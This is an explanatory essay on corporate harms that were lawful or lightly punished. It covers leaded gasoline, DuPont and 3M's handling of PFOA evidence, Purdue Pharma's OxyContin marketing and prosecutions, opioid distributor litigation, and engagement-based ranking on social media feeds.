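Kehoe found lead in nearly everyone he tested and concluded that a certain amount was normal. His early work used men at the same plant who did not handle the additive directly as the comparison group. Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, saw the flaw in this reasoning. According to Caltech, he estimated natural lead levels from geological evidence in 1965 and concluded that Americans carried up to 100 times as much lead as their preindustrial ancestors. A typical level could therefore be far above the natural one, and nobody could assume it was safe.

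Patterson also doubted that harm began only at levels where doctors could see it. Kehoe had told the Senate that lead poisoning did not occur in young children with less than about 80 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood. American health authorities now recommend follow-up at 3.5 micrograms per deciliter, less than a twentieth of Kehoe's figure.

Patterson had shown that exposure was widespread but had little direct evidence of damage. Herbert Needleman, a pediatrician and psychiatrist, supplied some in 1979. He collected baby teeth from Massachusetts schoolchildren, because teeth record exposure over several years. None of the children had obvious lead poisoning, but those with the most lead in their teeth scored about four points lower on IQ tests than those with the least, after adjustments for family background. *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* gives 1979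 as the year of the first convincing evidence of IQ loss at relatively low exposure.

The law had already changed by then. The Clean Air Act of 1970 let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. The agency limited lead in 1973, and Ethyl sued, arguing that the agency first had to prove actual harm. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the D.C. Circuit ruled 5–4 for the agency. The majority held that endangering people means exposing them to a significant risk. This ended the Kehoe rule for fuel additives, because regulators could now act on incomplete evidence before the harm was certain.

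Leaded gasoline was phased out partly for health reasons and partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, which carmakers were fitting to meet new exhaust limits. From 1974, most large gas stations therefore had to sell unleaded fuel. The EPA cut the lead allowed in leaded gasoline by about 90% in 1985 and 1986, and a ban for road vehicles took effect in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in 2021, but piston-engine aircraft still use it.

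### How much damage lead did

McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated how many IQ points Americans alive in 2015 had lost to childhood lead exposure. They used a national health survey that tested the blood of 11,616 young children between 1976 and 2016. For children born earlier, they predicted blood lead from the amount of leaded gasoline the country used each year, based on the relationship between the two from 1976 to 1993. They grouped people by childhood blood lead, applied a published estimate of the IQ loss at each level, and added up the losses.

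The total loss was 824 million IQ points, or 2.6 points per person. People born from 1966 to 1970 lost the most, an average of 5.9 points. More than 170 million people had exceeded the level that called for medical attention in 2015.

The margin of error on that last figure is under 2%, but it leaves out the main uncertainties. The figures for children before 1976 are predictions, and the relationship with gasoline may have been different then. Blood tests also measure lead from paint and pipes, so gasoline did not cause the whole loss, although McFarland and colleagues call gasoline the dominant source from the 1940s to the late 1980s.

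The IQ estimates, which come from a pooled analysis of studies from several countries, are uncertain too. A critic who had originally worked on the analysis objected that only one of four measures of exposure was significantly linked to IQ among the least exposed children. Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2006) replied in *Lead and IQ in Children* that they had decided in advance to focus on whichever measure predicted IQ best, and that other studies favored the same one. Even so, choosing the strongest predictor could exaggerate the effect somewhat.

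Poor children tended to have more lead in their blood, and poverty itself affects test scores. *The Effects of the Flint water crisis on the educational outcomes* acknowledges that this confounding may affect much of the research, but it also cites newer studies that were designed to separate cause from correlation and still found harm. Even if the true effect were half the estimate, the loss would exceed 400 million points.

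### What 3M and DuPont knew

PFAS are a family of more than 12,000 chemicals with carbon-fluorine bonds. These bonds make them useful for resisting heat and water, but also keep them from breaking down in the environment. In 1951 DuPont began using one of them, PFOA, which it bought from 3M, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. By 2003 the plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds of PFOA into the air, the ground and the Ohio River.

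Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, used documents from later lawsuits to reconstruct what the companies knew:

- By the early 1960s, DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits.
- In 1978, 3M ended a study of PFOS, a close relative of PFOA, after 20 days because all the exposed monkeys had died.
- By the end of the 1970s, DuPont knew that PFOA builds up in the body.
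- In 1981, 3M told DuPont that exposed rats had produced offspring with eye defects. DuPont monitored the babies of seven women who worked with PFOA, and two had defects of the eyes or nostrils.
- In 1984, DuPont employees quietly collected tap water near the plant and found PFOA in it.
- In 1988, DuPont learned that PFOA causes cancer in animals.

Some of this evidence was weak. Seven births are too few to establish anything, and birth defects were not among the conditions that independent scientists later linked to PFOA. But DuPont took the risk seriously enough to move women out of the PFOA unit, without telling the authorities or the people who drank the water.

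### A law that left old chemicals alone

Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976, after lobbying by DuPont and other chemical companies. The act let the EPA review new chemicals but allowed those already in use, including PFOA, to stay on the market. The agency could not restrict an existing chemical, or even order tests, without evidence of substantial risk, and in practice that evidence had to come from the manufacturers.

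The act did require companies to report any information that pointed to a substantial risk. Companies could tell themselves that a risk was real but not substantial, and many evidently did. When the EPA offered in 1991 to reduce penalties for late reports, it received 11,000, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined.

That same year, DuPont's scientists asked for money to study the effects of PFOA on people. Executives decided to "do the study after we are sued." Refusing to fund a study was probably legal, but withholding a reportable result was illegal, even if the emissions broke no rule.

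In the 1990s a West Virginia farmer, Wilbur Tennant, watched his cattle die after they drank from a creek near a DuPont landfill. His family's lawyer, Robert Bilott, found a passing mention of PFOA among tens of thousands of company documents. A class action followed on behalf of about 70,000 people whose water was contaminated. DuPont settled it in 2004 and agreed to let an independent panel of scientists determine how PFOA affected health.

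Bilott's team then spent $70 million of the settlement on research. They paid residents $400 each to give blood and answer questions, and about 65,000 took part. In 2012 the panel linked PFOA to kidney cancer, testicular cancer, thyroid disease, ulcerative colitis, high cholesterol and high blood pressure in pregnancy. About 3,500 people with these conditions had claims against DuPont. After several juries awarded plaintiffs between $1.6 million and $12.5 million, the company settled the remaining claims in 2017 for about $670 million.

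The EPA had pursued the reporting failures separately. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $16.5 million without admitting it had broken the law. That was about two months of the profit its executives had thought was at stake in 1984, even at their lowest estimate and before adjusting for inflation. 3M settled similar claims over late reporting for about $1.5 million in 2006.

### Whether pollution paid

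In May 1984, after the tap water results, DuPont's business heads met to decide whether to stop using PFOA, keep using it and burn the waste, or carry on as before. The medical and legal departments favored stopping. The executives carried on as before, and the company more than doubled its use of PFOA.

Shapira and Zingales asked whether this was the profitable choice. They converted each cost and benefit to its value in 1984:

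| Item | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| Profit from using PFOA | $1.1 billion |
| Cost of an incinerator for the waste | $18.8 million |
| Harm to the health of people nearby | $369 million |
| Penalties and settlements DuPont later paid | About $100 million |

The incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. The estimate of harm is deliberately low, since it covers only the 70,000 people closest to the plant and the six conditions the panel identified, and leaves out environmental damage. Even this estimate is almost 20 times the cost of the incinerator, so society would have been better off if DuPont had built it.

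For DuPont, the relevant cost was the expected penalty, as in Becker's model. The company paid about $1.1 billion from 1997 to 2017, including the cost of medical monitoring. But at the 9.8% interest rate that Shapira and Zingales use, the $670 million paid in 2017 was worth only about $31 million in 1984. All the payments together were worth about $100 million in 1984, and most of that came from the 2005 payments.

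If p is the chance of being caught and punished, the incinerator was worth buying only when

p × $100 million > $18.8 million,

or when p was above about 19%. Shapira and Zingales doubt that executives thought the risk was so high. Bilott normally defended chemical companies. DuPont's own lawyers had written candid emails without realizing that opponents could obtain them. West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let exposed people sue for the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill, and Bilott's team then used settlement money for research instead of sharing it out. If each of these four events had an even chance, all four together had a chance of about 6%.

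That argument is weaker than it looks because it gives the odds of only one route to punishment. Any detailed history seems unlikely in hindsight, and DuPont could have been caught in other ways. For instance, a DuPont scientist might have spoken out, as one 3M employee did.

Other assumptions affect the result in different directions. The $18.8 million figure assumes the incinerator runs forever, and stopping it in 2013 would lower the figure to about $15 million and the break-even chance to 15%. But DuPont had already been releasing PFOA for 33 years, so an incinerator could not have prevented all the later lawsuits and was a worse investment than the formula implies. Shapira and Zingales also leave out damage to the company's reputation.

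Nobody has found evidence that the executives did this calculation. A memo from the 1984 meeting records a consensus that PFOA was not a health hazard at low levels, and Shapira and Zingales found no clear evidence that senior managers consciously chose to harm anyone. The documents do show that the company expected serious legal trouble and avoided learning more.

### What would have changed the answer

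The simplest remedy would have been a rule requiring the incinerator. The incinerator would have cost DuPont less than 2% of its profit from PFOA, but no regulator knew enough to write the rule.

Larger fines would have raised the expected penalty, but Shapira and Zingales warn that such fines also give a company more reason to hide evidence. They see more promise in shortening the delay before a company pays. If DuPont had paid the same amounts ten years sooner, the payments would have been worth $255 million in 1984, and the incinerator would have made financial sense if the chance of punishment was above 7.4%. Courts could get a similar effect by charging compound interest from the date of the harm, so a company would no longer gain by delaying a case.

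They would also pay whistleblowers a share of the penalty in pollution cases. One DuPont employee later said he had kept quiet because his paycheck supported his family, and a reward of several million dollars might have changed his mind. For chemicals that don't break down, they would reverse the Kehoe rule and require companies to show that a chemical is safe first. They concede that Europe's more cautious approach has not yet controlled PFAS effectively, partly because of industry lobbying. Congress took a step in this direction in 2016 by requiring the EPA to assess existing chemicals as well as new ones.

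The kind of shareholder vote that Hart and Zingales recommend would probably have failed at DuPont in 1984. A large shareholder had a great deal to lose, and the other shareholders would have voted without the evidence.

### Replacement chemicals and the limits in late 2026

DuPont stopped using PFOA by 2013 and switched to GenX, another PFAS. This was similar to the river plant's switch to the unregulated solvent, except that GenX was partly regulated. The EPA reviewed it as a new chemical and in 2009 allowed its use on the condition that DuPont capture or destroy 99% of emissions. In 2017 North Carolina residents learned that their drinking water contained GenX from a plant then run by Chemours, which DuPont had spun off in 2015.

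GenX leaves the body faster than PFOA, but Shapira and Zingales cite research suggesting that chemicals of this type may be more toxic. GenX's long-term effects on people remain uncertain. It could be an improvement, but people have again been drinking a chemical before learning its risks.

The first federal limits on PFAS in drinking water came in April 2024. *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards* (Jones, 2026) lists them as 4 parts per trillion for PFOA and PFOS, and 10 for GenX and two other PFAS, with a separate rule for certain mixtures. DuPont's early guideline for community water, 1 part per billion, was 250 times the current limit for PFOA. After the water around the plant exceeded that guideline, a team DuPont had set up with the state regulator replaced it with a guideline of 150 parts per billion.

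On May 18, 2026, the EPA proposed to drop the limits for GenX, the two other PFAS and the mixtures. It also proposed to give water systems two more years, until 2031, to meet the limits for PFOA and PFOS, according to the Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*. EPA's *Proposed PFOA and PFOS Compliance Extension Rule* (2026) still described the extension as a proposal in October. Neither change was final as of November 21, so the 2024 limits remained in force.

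These limits apply to water utilities, not to the companies that made the chemicals. Utilities have recovered some of their costs through lawsuits. In 2023, 3M agreed to pay American water systems at least $10.3 billion over 13 years, and DuPont, Chemours and Corteva agreed to pay $1.185 billion. The second settlement has little effect on the 1984 calculation. Even if DuPont had owed all of it, and owed it all for PFOA from West Virginia, it would have been worth about $30 million in 1984, which would lower the break-even chance from 19% to about 14%.

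Regulators still lack basic information about who releases PFAS. PBS News' *Trump administration stalled a survey of PFAS in wastewater* (2026) cites two former officials who say the administration held up a study of which industries discharge PFAS.

### How much of the harm was lawful

Selling leaded gasoline is the clearest case of lawful conduct that was later banned, though leaded aviation fuel is still lawful. Ethyl sold leaded gasoline openly, challenged the 1973 limits in court, as it was entitled to, and lost. A company that obeyed every law in force could have sold it for decades and contributed to most of the same damage.

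The PFOA emissions are harder to classify. No federal limit on PFOA in drinking water existed at the time, though Chicago Booth, the business school where Zingales teaches, describes the emissions as a violation of environmental rules. The clearest rulings came from juries, which found DuPont negligent in 2015 and 2016. The emissions therefore fit best with conduct whose legality was disputed and that was later held unlawful. DuPont's lawyers could have defended them in 1984 if nobody had seen the company's files, but a court that had seen the tap water results and the price of an incinerator might well have ruled against the company.

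Withholding the results from the EPA counts as unlawful conduct that was lightly punished, although no court ruled on it because the case was settled. A law-following agent in charge of the plant would have reported what it knew about the pregnant workers in 1981 and about the tap water in 1984, unless it could honestly have judged the risk insubstantial. The public would then have had a chance to learn about PFOA almost 20 years earlier. It is uncertain how much this would have helped, because the EPA took more than two decades after it found out to limit PFOA in drinking water.

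## Opioids and the limits of regulatory approval

American drug companies already work under the reverse of the Kehoe rule. They can't sell a new drug until the FDA has reviewed evidence that it is safe and effective. This system did not prevent the opioid epidemic. *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve* (Mulvihill, 2026) links the epidemic to more than 900,000 deaths in the United States since 1999.

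Opioids are drugs that act like morphine. They relieve severe pain, but they are addictive and an overdose can stop a person's breathing. When the FDA reviews an opioid, it relies mostly on studies from the company that wants to sell it, and these mostly cover patients who take the drug as directed. After approval, the company can answer critics by pointing to the FDA's decision and to the doctors who write the prescriptions.

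### What the FDA approved in 1995

OxyContin is a tablet that releases oxycodone, an opioid about twice as potent as morphine, over 12 hours. Purdue Pharma developed it when many experts thought doctors treated pain too cautiously. The World Health Organization had called inadequate pain treatment a serious public health concern since 1986, according to GAO's *OxyContin Abuse and Diversion and Efforts to Address the Problem* (2003), a report by Congress's audit office.

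Purdue later described the approval in an *Agreed Statement of Facts* filed with the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Virginia in 2007. Purdue's clinical studies showed that OxyContin taken every 12 hours was as safe and effective as ordinary oxycodone taken every six, but the company had no clinical studies showing that OxyContin was less addictive or less open to abuse. The FDA's internal reviews found no significant advantage except less frequent dosing, and one reviewer wrote, "I would not allow a 'better' claim."

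The label that the FDA approved that December nevertheless stated that the tablets' delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug". FDA officials told GAO they had expected slow release to make OxyContin less attractive to drug abusers and had not realized that people could dissolve the tablets and inject them. A slow-release tablet holds more of the drug than an ordinary one, and crushing it releases the whole dose at once. GAO suggested that the label's routine warning against crushing the tablets may have shown abusers how to misuse them.

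### How sales staff used the label

Early in 1995, Purdue's market researchers had asked 40 doctors about using OxyContin for pain not caused by cancer. Some saw its potential for abuse as its biggest drawback. Sales representatives could answer that concern with the sentence on the label, and supervisors told them to do so.

Some representatives went much further than the label. They told doctors that OxyContin caused no "buzz", was less addictive than faster-acting opioids, and could be used to "weed out" addicts. They also claimed that the drug was hard to extract from the tablets, although Purdue had recovered about 68% of it from a crushed tablet in its own study.

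The FDA caught one misleading claim before OxyContin's launch. Purdue's draft advertisements said the drug produced "fewer peaks and valleys" in the blood than ordinary oxycodone. The agency asked for a graph showing both drugs, and Purdue replied in January 1996 that it had deleted the claim. In 1998 a pharmacist working for Purdue taught a version of the claim to all the company's district sales managers, using a graph that did not show the real trial data.

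Purdue also misused a study. A 2000 article that Purdue employees helped draft suggested that arthritis patients on low doses could stop taking OxyContin abruptly without withdrawal symptoms. In February 2001, an internal review listed 11 patients in the study with possible withdrawal symptoms. An employee asked whether to publish the findings or withhold them because they might "add to the current negative press", and a supervisor decided against publishing. Over the next few months, Purdue gave its representatives 10,615 more copies of the article. Retraction Watch's *JAMA journal won't retract oxycodone paper despite author request, citing no 'falsification'* reports that the journal has since refused to retract the article.

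Under American law, a drug is misbranded if its labeling is misleading in any way, including by leaving out important facts. "Labeling" covers brochures and reprinted articles as well as the leaflet in the package. Misbranding is a felony if the seller intends to defraud or mislead.

Much of the campaign was lawful. The label allowed OxyContin for moderate to severe pain lasting more than a few days, so Purdue could recommend it for back pain as well as cancer pain. The company doubled its sales force between 1996 and 2001 and concentrated on the doctors who already prescribed the most opioids. By 2003, nearly half of the doctors prescribing OxyContin worked in primary care, and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) worried that many had too little training in treating pain. In July 2001 the FDA revised the label, dropping the claim about abuse and adding the agency's strongest type of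 warning.

### Two guilty pleas

In 2007 the Purdue Frederick Company, an affiliate of Purdue Pharma, pleaded guilty to misbranding OxyContin with intent to defraud or mislead. It admitted that from December 1995 to June 2001 some supervisors and employees had promoted the drug as less addictive, less likely to be abused and less likely to cause withdrawal than other pain medicines.

The maximum criminal fine was $500,000. Purdue agreed to pay about $600 million, including $276 million in forfeited proceeds, $160 million to government health programs and $130 million to settle private claims. The total was about 21% of the $2.8 billion it had received from OxyContin over roughly the same period. It is unclear how much of that revenue came from the false claims, so the penalty may or may not have exceeded the gain. OxyContin sales kept growing and reached $3.1 billion in 2010.

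Three executives pleaded guilty to a lesser charge that required no proof that they knew about the misbranding. They paid $34.5 million between them and avoided prison. Judge James Jones, in his *Opinion and Order* accepting the pleas, called the lack of prison time a close question.

Purdue pleaded guilty to three more felonies in November 2020. It admitted deceiving the DEA from May 2007, the month it signed the first plea agreement, until at least March 2017. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Pleads Guilty to Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies*, Purdue told the agency that it had an effective program to keep its drugs off the illegal market. Meanwhile, it marketed opioids to more than 100 doctors and other providers it had good reason to suspect of supplying that market. It also gave the DEA misleading prescription data to raise the amount it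 was allowed to manufacture. The other two felonies were conspiracies to pay kickbacks to two doctors and to an electronic health records company.

The government made further accusations that Purdue did not admit and no court decided. One, described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Global Resolution of Criminal and Civil Investigations*, was that Purdue's representatives met more than 300 times with a doctor whom patients called "the Candyman".

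The fines, forfeiture and civil claims came to $8.3 billion, but the government agreed to collect only $225 million, less than 3%. In return, Purdue had to settle with the states, local governments and others who were suing it. The company could not have paid everyone. Its owners, members of the Sackler family, received about $10.7 billion from it between 2008 and 2018, though they said nearly half went to pay taxes for the business. Prosecutors charged no individuals. Mulvihill reports that the judge who sentenced the company in April 2026 remarked that she had sent drug dealers to prison for selling OxyContin.

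### Prescription forms in triplicate

A minor paperwork rule may have prevented more harm than either prosecution. When OxyContin went on sale in 1996, California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas required doctors to write prescriptions for strong opioids on forms with three copies. The doctor and the pharmacy each kept one, and the third went to a state agency that looked for suspicious prescribing.

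Alpert, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts*, obtained Purdue documents from earlier lawsuits and investigations. In 1995 the company's researchers found that doctors in the triplicate states disliked the extra work and feared that the government would question their judgment. The researchers concluded that these doctors would write too few prescriptions to justify a separate marketing effort, and recommended promoting OxyContin only in the other states.

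Alpert and colleagues measured how overdose deaths changed after the launch in each group of states, then subtracted the change in the triplicate states from the change in the others. This cancels out permanent differences between the groups. The method assumes that deaths would have followed similar trends in both groups without OxyContin, which looks reasonable because the trends had been similar since 1983, though the triplicate states had started with higher death rates.

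By 2000, the other states were receiving more than 2.5 times as much OxyContin per person, and their overdose deaths had begun to rise faster:

| Period | Extra overdose deaths per 100,000 people each year | Increase over the expected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | 1.3 | 31% |
| 2001–2010 | 4.5 | 68% |
| 2011–2017 | 7.8 | 76% |

Estimates imply that states without a triplicate prescription form requirement when OxyContin arrived would have had 34% fewer overdose deaths from 1996 to 2017 with one.

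The five states had all dropped the forms by 2004, but their advantage kept growing. Alpert and colleagues think the main reason is marketing. Purdue kept sending its representatives to doctors who already prescribed a lot, so it continued to neglect the states it had neglected at the start. In Indiana and Michigan, which had used triplicate forms until 1994, deaths rose almost exactly as they did in states that had never used the forms. If the forms had created lasting habits of caution, deaths in those two states should have stayed low.

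Another test involved hydrocodone, a similar opioid that mostly did not require the forms. Its distribution was nearly identical in both groups of states, so people in the triplicate states were not simply less interested in opioids.

The study has no state-by-state figures for Purdue's marketing in the launch years, and its earliest such data are from 2013. Five states is a small group, although Alpert and colleagues rarely found effects this large when they picked states at random. Fentanyl, a much stronger opioid that caused many of the later deaths, reached eastern drug markets first, and California, Idaho and Texas are farther west. The results held up in comparisons within broad regions, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

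The forms made prescribing slightly more trouble for doctors. That was enough to change where Purdue, a profit-seeking company, spent its marketing budget, though the forms didn't ban anything or punish the company. Even in 2001, only about 58% of California's doctors had asked for the forms, so the rest couldn't prescribe these opioids. Some patients in severe pain probably went without effective treatment as a result, and the study's death counts don't include that harm.

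### The 2010 reformulation

In 2010 Purdue replaced OxyContin with tablets that were harder to crush or dissolve. *Purdue's development of abuse-deterrent formulation opioids as a response to market competition* presents the change as a commercial decision. In 2013 the FDA refused to allow generic copies of the old tablets because they were easier to abuse. The refusal also protected Purdue from cheaper competitors.

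OxyContin misuse fell, but some people who had misused it switched to heroin. Earlier research by members of the same team found that heroin deaths rose faster after 2010 in states where more people had misused OxyContin. In a 2019 paper, William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power estimated that each opioid death the new tablets prevented was offset by a heroin death. Fentanyl later contaminated much of the heroin supply, and deaths from fentanyl and similar drugs also grew faster in the states where more people had misused OxyContin.

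A safer tablet would probably have done more good in 1996, when fewer people were addicted.

### The distributors' duty to report

Wholesale distributors carry opioids from manufacturers to pharmacies. Federal rules require them to look for suspicious orders, such as those of unusual size or frequency, and report them to the DEA. No fixed number of pills makes an order suspicious, so each distributor has to set its own threshold. Distributors also report all their deliveries of strong opioids, so the DEA had a record of where the drugs went. But a 2016 law made it harder for the agency to halt shipments.

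Thousands of local governments sued opioid companies, often for public nuisance. Courts disagreed about whether that claim fits the sale of a legal drug. In 2019 an Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million for misleading marketing. The Oklahoma Supreme Court reversed the judgment in 2021. It held that the state's nuisance law did not cover making and selling a lawful product, and noted that the company could not control how people used its drugs after the sale.

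Cabell County, West Virginia, and its largest city, Huntington, sued the three largest distributors, McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen (now Cencora). The county and city lost at trial in 2022. Judge David Faber ruled that nuisance law did not apply and that the companies had met their duty to report suspicious orders.

The Fourth Circuit federal appeals court reversed both conclusions in October 2025. According to Carrier Management (2025), it found that the distributors had repeatedly filled orders above their own thresholds without telling the DEA. Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *Tort* (2025) reports the court's holding that distributing opioids can be a nuisance in West Virginia if it unreasonably harms an indefinite number of people. The court sent the case back to Faber to weigh the evidence again and did not order the companies to pay. Bloomberg Law's *Opioid Distributors Must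 Face $2.5 Billion Suit After Ruling* (2025) puts the amount at stake at $2.5 billion.

Defense lawyers object that federal judges should not expand a state's law on their own. Alexander (2025), in *Fourth Circuit Revives Problematic Public Nuisance Claim*, adds that public nuisance is a poor fit for harm from products, according to an influential legal treatise. But the Fourth Circuit had asked West Virginia's highest court for an answer, and according to the law firm Dechert, that court declined to give one in May 2025, citing disputed facts. By July, federal judges in the state also disagreed. A distributor that sincerely tried to predict how a court would apply nuisance law could have reached either answer. The reporting duty was clearer, at least for orders that a company's own system had flagged as too large.

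### The settlements and Purdue's bankruptcy

Most companies settled before courts answered these questions. The three distributors and Johnson & Johnson agreed in 2021 to pay up to $26 billion. Settlements by drugmakers, wholesalers and pharmacies now exceed $50 billion, most of it for dealing with the overdose epidemic.

Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019. Under its first plan, the Sacklers would have paid up to $6 billion and gained protection from opioid lawsuits, including those from victims who had not agreed to give up their claims. The Supreme Court rejected the plan 5–4 in *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024). It held that bankruptcy law does not let a court extinguish claims against people who are not themselves bankrupt unless the claimants consent.

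A new plan worth $7.4 billion took effect on May 1, 2026. The Sacklers will pay up to $7 billion of this over 15 years, and only people and governments that accept the deal give up the right to sue them. Individual victims expect about $8,000 to $16,000 each if they can show they were harmed, which is hard for those who no longer have decades-old prescriptions. Purdue's business passed to a new company, Knoa Pharma, which still makes opioids but may not market them. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Announces $7.4 Billion Purdue Pharma and Sackler Family Opioid* (2026), the settlement also permanently bars the Sacklers from selling opioids in the United States and requires the release of more than 30 million documents.

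### The companies' defense

A Purdue lawyer argued in 2018 that the opioid epidemic "is not caused by Purdue's sale of its legal ...". He blamed doctors who wrote improper prescriptions and people who obtained drugs illegally. Many patients did have severe pain that other medicines had not relieved, and each of them needed a prescription from a licensed doctor to get the company's drugs legally.

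This argument worked well in court for years. Injured patients had to show that Purdue's misconduct had caused their own injuries. In one case the doctor testified that a better warning would not have changed his decision to prescribe OxyContin, and the patient lost. The argument is weaker where Purdue's representatives had misled the doctor, because the doctor's independent judgment was based on false information.

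Illicit fentanyl, which these companies did not sell, also caused a large share of the deaths after about 2014. But Alpert and colleagues found that fentanyl deaths rose faster in the states where Purdue had marketed OxyContin most heavily. That suggests early prescribing created some of the demand that traffickers later met.

### What a law-abiding seller could have done

A company that obeyed the law could still have sold OxyContin and hired hundreds of people to recommend it to family doctors. Both were lawful then and still are for every company except Knoa. Until July 2001, the company could also have used the label sentence that the FDA had approved, so using it counts as conduct that was lawful and later banned. But for a company that had Purdue's extraction study, using the sentence might not have been lawful even then, because quoting it without the study's result could have been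 misleading.

The false sales claims, the kickbacks and the deception of the DEA were illegal, but for years they went undetected or were punished lightly. The distributors' nuisance liability is still disputed, and their settlements don't resolve it.

It is uncertain how much harm the lawful part of the business would have done on its own. The triplicate study measures the combined effect of OxyContin's launch and marketing, so it can't separate the effect of honest promotion from that of fraud. Doctors' worries about abuse suggest that Purdue would have sold much less if it had been honest. Yet OxyContin's sales were higher in 2010, long after the FDA had removed the sentence about abuse, than in 2000. But Purdue was breaking other laws by then, and many doctors had learned to prescribe the drug while the company was misleading them.

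## Social media platforms and the pursuit of engagement

A social media company can change what millions of Americans see on their phones without anyone's permission, whereas Purdue needed the FDA's permission before it could sell OxyContin. Until recently, users could rarely sue over the results of such changes. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube are free and earn most of their money from advertising, so their income depends on engagement, meaning how long people stay and how often they click, comment and share.

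### How a feed chooses what to show

Facebook always has far more posts available than a user will ever read. A ranking system picks among them in four steps:

1. It gathers candidates, such as recent posts from friends, groups and accounts the user follows, along with some from strangers.
2. For each post, statistical models trained on past behavior estimate how likely the user is to like it, share it or comment on it.
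3. The system multiplies each probability by a weight that engineers have chosen, and adds up the results.
4. It drops banned or repetitive posts and shows the rest in order of score, highest first.

Suppose three posts compete for the top of someone's feed:

| Post | Like | Plain share | Long comment | Score with equal weights | Score with weights of 1, 5 and 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 2% | 0.23 | 0.85 |
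| A cooking video | 10% | 6% | 1% | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| An accusation against a local politician | 4% | 3% | 6% | 0.13 | 1.99 |

With equal weights, the photo comes first and the accusation last. With the second set of weights, the accusation comes first by a wide margin, although the user is less likely to respond to it than to either of the others. If the accusation is false, it harms the politician, but the score does not include that harm, just as the river plant's accounts did not include the dead fish.

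In 2018, Facebook adopted weights much like the second set. It said it wanted to encourage "meaningful social interactions", and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told users he expected them to spend less time on the site as a result. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) used leaked documents to show that the company was also worried because people were commenting and posting less. Under the new formula, a like earned one point, a plain share five, and a substantial comment thirty.

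Staff soon reported side effects. One Polish political party told Facebook that the change had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80%. In 2020 employees proposed weakening a boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of sharing. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg did not want to apply the fix broadly if it meant "a material tradeoff" with the interactions measure. Facebook replied that its algorithm was not the source of the world's divisions.

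Some of the harm did not even increase engagement. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that Facebook at first gave the angry-face reaction five times the weight of a like. When it cut that weight to zero in 2020, users saw less misinformation and disturbing material, and their activity on the site did not fall.

### Why the law left design alone

In the early 1990s, an American court protected an online service that didn't screen its users' posts. In 1995 another court held that a service that removed some posts could be liable for the rest, as a newspaper would be. The two rulings gave companies a reason not to moderate at all. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, under which a website is not treated as the publisher of what its users post. The person who wrote a libelous post is still liable for it.

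Courts have read the law broadly. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that it covered Facebook's recommendations as well as its hosting, since arranging other people's posts is part of what publishers do. Another appeals court made a narrow exception in 2021, when it let parents sue Snap, the owner of Snapchat, over a filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving. Their claim didn't depend on any user's post, because Snap had built the filter itself.

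Legislatures could have regulated feeds directly, but the First Amendment limits them too. The Supreme Court said in 2024 that the amendment protects a platform's choices about what to include in a feed. An appeals court has also blocked a California rule that restricted platforms from showing minors "like" counts (Kosseff, 2026, *The First Amendment Problems With Meta's $17 Billion Deal*). The European Union and Australia have gone further. The EU requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user, and Australia has barred children under 16 from holding accounts since December 2025.

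Lawmakers also had little proof of harm to act on. The companies held the best data, and outside researchers could rarely run an experiment without their help.

### What experiments found

The most direct test of engagement ranking is *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025). In early 2023, 806 Twitter users rated posts that the algorithm had chosen for them and the newest posts from accounts they followed. Among political posts, 62% of the algorithm's choices expressed anger, compared with 52% of the newest ones, and 46% attacked the other political side, compared with 38%. Users said the algorithm's political posts made them feel worse about their opponents.

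The users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but not its political posts. One possible reason is that the code Twitter published that spring gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like, and people often reply because they are annoyed. Ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced the hostility, though it may also have shown them fewer posts from the other political side.

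Seeing angrier posts doesn't necessarily change people's politics. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to give randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw fewer uncivil posts on Facebook, but more posts from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. Their political attitudes and dislike of the other party did not measurably change.

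This null result deserves weight because it comes from more than 20,000 users on each platform. But Facebook had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the election, and critics later pointed out that these made the ordinary feed better than usual. Switching the algorithm off also may not undo its earlier effects. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that turning the algorithm on moved users' opinions in a conservative direction, while turning it off had no comparable effect. Users had followed new accounts they saw in the ranked feed, and they kept seeing those accounts after the algorithm was turned off.

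For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid a random group to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The group gained about an hour a day, knew less about the news and held less polarized views on political issues. Their well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, which is a small gain, since one standard deviation is roughly the distance between an average person and someone happier than 84% of people.

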